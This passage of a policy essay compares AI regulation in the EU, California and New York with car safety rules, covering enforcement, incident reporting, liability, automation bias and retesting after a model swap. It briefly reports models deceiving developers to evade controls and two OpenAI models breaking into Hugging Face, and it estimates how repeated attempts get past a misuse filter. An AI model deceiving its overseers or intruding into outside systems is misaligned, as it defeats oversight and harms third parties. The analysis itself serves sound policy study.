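The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, have the model withdrawn and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $2 billion. If skipping a month of required testing saved the company $300 million, a 15% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. The threat is greater for a small developer, since €15 million is most of MiniMax's gross profit for the first half of 2026.

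That chance depends on whether anybody checks. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer yet, so the effect of its powers is unknown.

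California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no rule sets a safety standard a model has to meet before release. A company under pressure could therefore write a less demanding plan, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

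The fine for breaking California's SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law more favorably, as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Those rules may be coming. On 18 November, California published recommendations for mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, though they are not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar transparency laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), while the federal framework relies on companies to regulate themselves (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

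### Incident reports and updates

Deadlines for reporting incidents carry over fairly directly. The California column below follows State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York column follows New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026).

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
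|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | no separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

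Older accounts of the RAISE Act list higher fines because they describe a version that New York has since replaced. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

A short deadline for reporting incidents achieves little if the law defines them narrowly. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is injured or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

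In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident unless the models deceived their developer. The EU could not yet enforce its own reporting duty. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog.

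The public will learn even less than the authorities. California and New York exempt the reports from public disclosure, and California's yearly summary, which starts in 2027, won't identify the models involved (Johnson (2025)). The reports can help officials find dangerous models but can't help customers choose safer ones.

Employees may be a better source of information about skipped tests. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, and the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel. In the model of carmakers that skip testing, the chance of being found out deters companies. An engineer who saw a company cancel an evaluation can report the cancellation before anyone gets hurt.

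Control of updates carries over less well. China sorts car updates by what they change and requires official permission for some. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial. A developer could reasonably treat slightly loosening a misuse filter as too small a change to report, even if it lets many more dangerous requests through.

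### Claims and independent tests

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't cover ordinary boasts about accuracy.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.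 It has not announced any findings.

Claims are easiest to police when they contain a number that can be tested. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when testing found 53% accuracy on ordinary text. A claim that a general-purpose model is "safe" contains no such number, so a regulator would have to compare it with the company's internal evidence. California's attorney general is trying something similar in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, which alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A quick result is unlikely, since the case against Tesla's use of "Autopilot" took more than two years.

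Published tests, such as those by Cisco and the US government's CAISI, can reveal large differences between models, but AI has no counterpart to Euro NCAP, whose ratings buyers see on most new cars. California's new SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors. Moses notes that developers don't have to hire them, although an audit can count in a company's favor in court. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

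Even excellent ratings would do more to prevent data leaks than misuse, which mostly harms people other than the customer.

### Liability, warranties and price floors

Liability would make developers pay for harm to strangers, which ratings can't do. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators removed liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue over violations, so they have to rely on ordinary law. Europe is going further with a revised EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for defects. It is due to cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims will still have to connect their injury to the software, though courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence.

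Several developers already offer business customers something like BYD's promise to pay for parking damage. For example, Microsoft has promised since 2023 to defend customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, provided they leave its filters on. The promise is a costly signal because a developer with worse filters would pay for more lawsuits. No major developer seems to offer a comparable guarantee for harm caused by dangerous advice or a hijacked agent.

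A price floor would suit AI poorly. Costs fall so fast that a regulator would have to revise the minimum every few months. The floor would not constrain a company with DeepSeek's estimated margins, and a floor on a developer's own service would have little effect when anyone can download the model for free. The EU code more directly addresses the temptation to cut safety budgets. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that Commitment 8 requires developers to give the people who manage risk "appropriate" staff, money and computing power. Officials would have to argue about what is appropriate for a company that is losing money.

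### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A motorway assistant is designed for a limited set of conditions, and its maker can prevent drivers from using it outside them. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request in dozens of languages, so nobody can list all the situations in which it will be used. China's 46 track tests for driver assistance cover a meaningful share of motorway hazards, but a test with the same number of questions would cover almost none of what people ask a chatbot.

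Unlike road hazards, some users of general-purpose AI also search for failures on purpose. The rule of three doesn't account for this because it assumes that tests resemble ordinary use. Suppose a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Blocking repeat offenders may therefore do more good than a slightly better filter.

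There is no agreed equivalent of crashes per kilometer either. Suppose two models each cause 10 harmful incidents in a month. The first answers 100 million short queries using 50 billion tokens, and the second carries out 20 million longer tasks using 100 billion tokens. The second model causes five times as many incidents per request but half as many per token. The California and New York laws don't require usage figures, so officials can't calculate either rate from the incident reports.

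Xiaomi could repair 116,887 cars by wireless update, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, though existing copies will keep working, and their owners can retrain them to refuse less. If Zhipu fixed a dangerous fault in GLM 5.3 Flash, each of the other companies selling the model would have to install the fix. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to use testing before release to catch most of the problems that carmakers can handle later through monitoring and updates.

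The company that builds a product often isn't the one that tested the model. This also happens when a carmaker buys a system from Huawei, but someone still needs approval for the finished car. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original, which few will. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In the meantime, companies can complain to the AI Office if they think a developer's documentation is inadequate.

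### How well people check AI output

Most AI products come with a warning that the model can make mistakes, which gives users roughly the same job as a driver supervising a Level 2 system. Experiments suggest that people do this job badly. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the most experienced group rated 46% correctly and the least experienced 20%.

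In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those who could use GPT-4 and 60% of those who could use it and had also received a short introduction to it. Training seems to protect users here no more reliably than reading the manual protects drivers.

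Both experiments are several years old, and current models make fewer mistakes. People may be even worse at catching mistakes when they are rarer, as they were with rare hazards in the driving clips. Checking also becomes less worthwhile. If each answer takes five minutes to check, a user finds an error every 50 minutes on average when one answer in 10 is wrong, but only every 83 hours when one in 1,000 is wrong, and very few people will keep checking for that long.

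AI users have an advantage over drivers because they rarely have to react within two seconds. They can look up a source, ask a colleague or, for software, run automatic tests. But usually nothing checks whether they are paying attention. A company could adapt a method from airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. If it planted 100 known errors in its AI's output and employees caught 30, it could estimate that they catch about 30% of similar errors.

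### Replacing a model with a cheaper one

Falling prices give companies a reason to change models often. Suppose an appliance retailer has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. It handles 2 million conversations a month at 3 cents each. A new model would cost 0.3 cents per conversation, saving $54,000 a month. Technicians have graded 60,000 of the old model's conversations and found no dangerous advice, so the rule of three puts the rate of such advice below 1 in 20,000 conversations with 95% confidence.

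| Evidence the retailer has | Does it transfer? | What the retailer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards and the risk it will accept | Yes, since it describes the product | Add any weaknesses peculiar to the new model |
| A $50 refund limit enforced by separate software | Yes | Check that the limit still works with the new model |
| Recordings of old conversations | Only customers' opening questions | Collect new exchanges, because later questions depended on the old answers |
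| Filters adjusted to the old model | Partly | Test them on the new model's wording |
| Rate of dangerous advice | No | Measure it again from zero |

The developer's safety report on the new model helps, particularly with misuse and hijacking, but it can't show how the model behaves with the retailer's instructions and product data, which the developer has never seen.

If grading a conversation costs $2, repeating the whole measurement costs $120,000, or a little over two months of savings. A retailer that changes models every three months would spend about three quarters of its savings on grading, so it would have a strong incentive to skip repeating the measurement.

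Scenario testing is much cheaper. Suppose only 1 conversation in 100 involves a risky subject such as gas or electrical repairs. To keep dangerous advice below 1 in 20,000 conversations, the model can fail on at most 1 risky conversation in 200. The retailer could show this for $1,200 by running 600 risky test conversations without a failure. The result holds only if the tests resemble what customers ask and the model gives no dangerous advice in conversations about other subjects.

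The retailer can check that assumption without endangering anyone by having the new model answer customers' opening questions in the background for a few weeks, while customers see only the old model's replies. It could then switch 1% of customers to the new model, or 20,000 conversations a month. If the new model gave dangerous advice once in 2,000 conversations, about ten cases would occur in the first month, compared with 1,000 if everyone had switched at once. Someone would have to read enough of those conversations to notice the dangerous advice.

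Few of the new AI laws require any of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the model's developer, and the EU's transparency rules mainly require the retailer to tell customers they are talking to an AI. Unless its assistant falls under other safety rules, the retailer decides how much to retest. Customers see the same chat window either way, so they can't reward a retailer that retests thoroughly.
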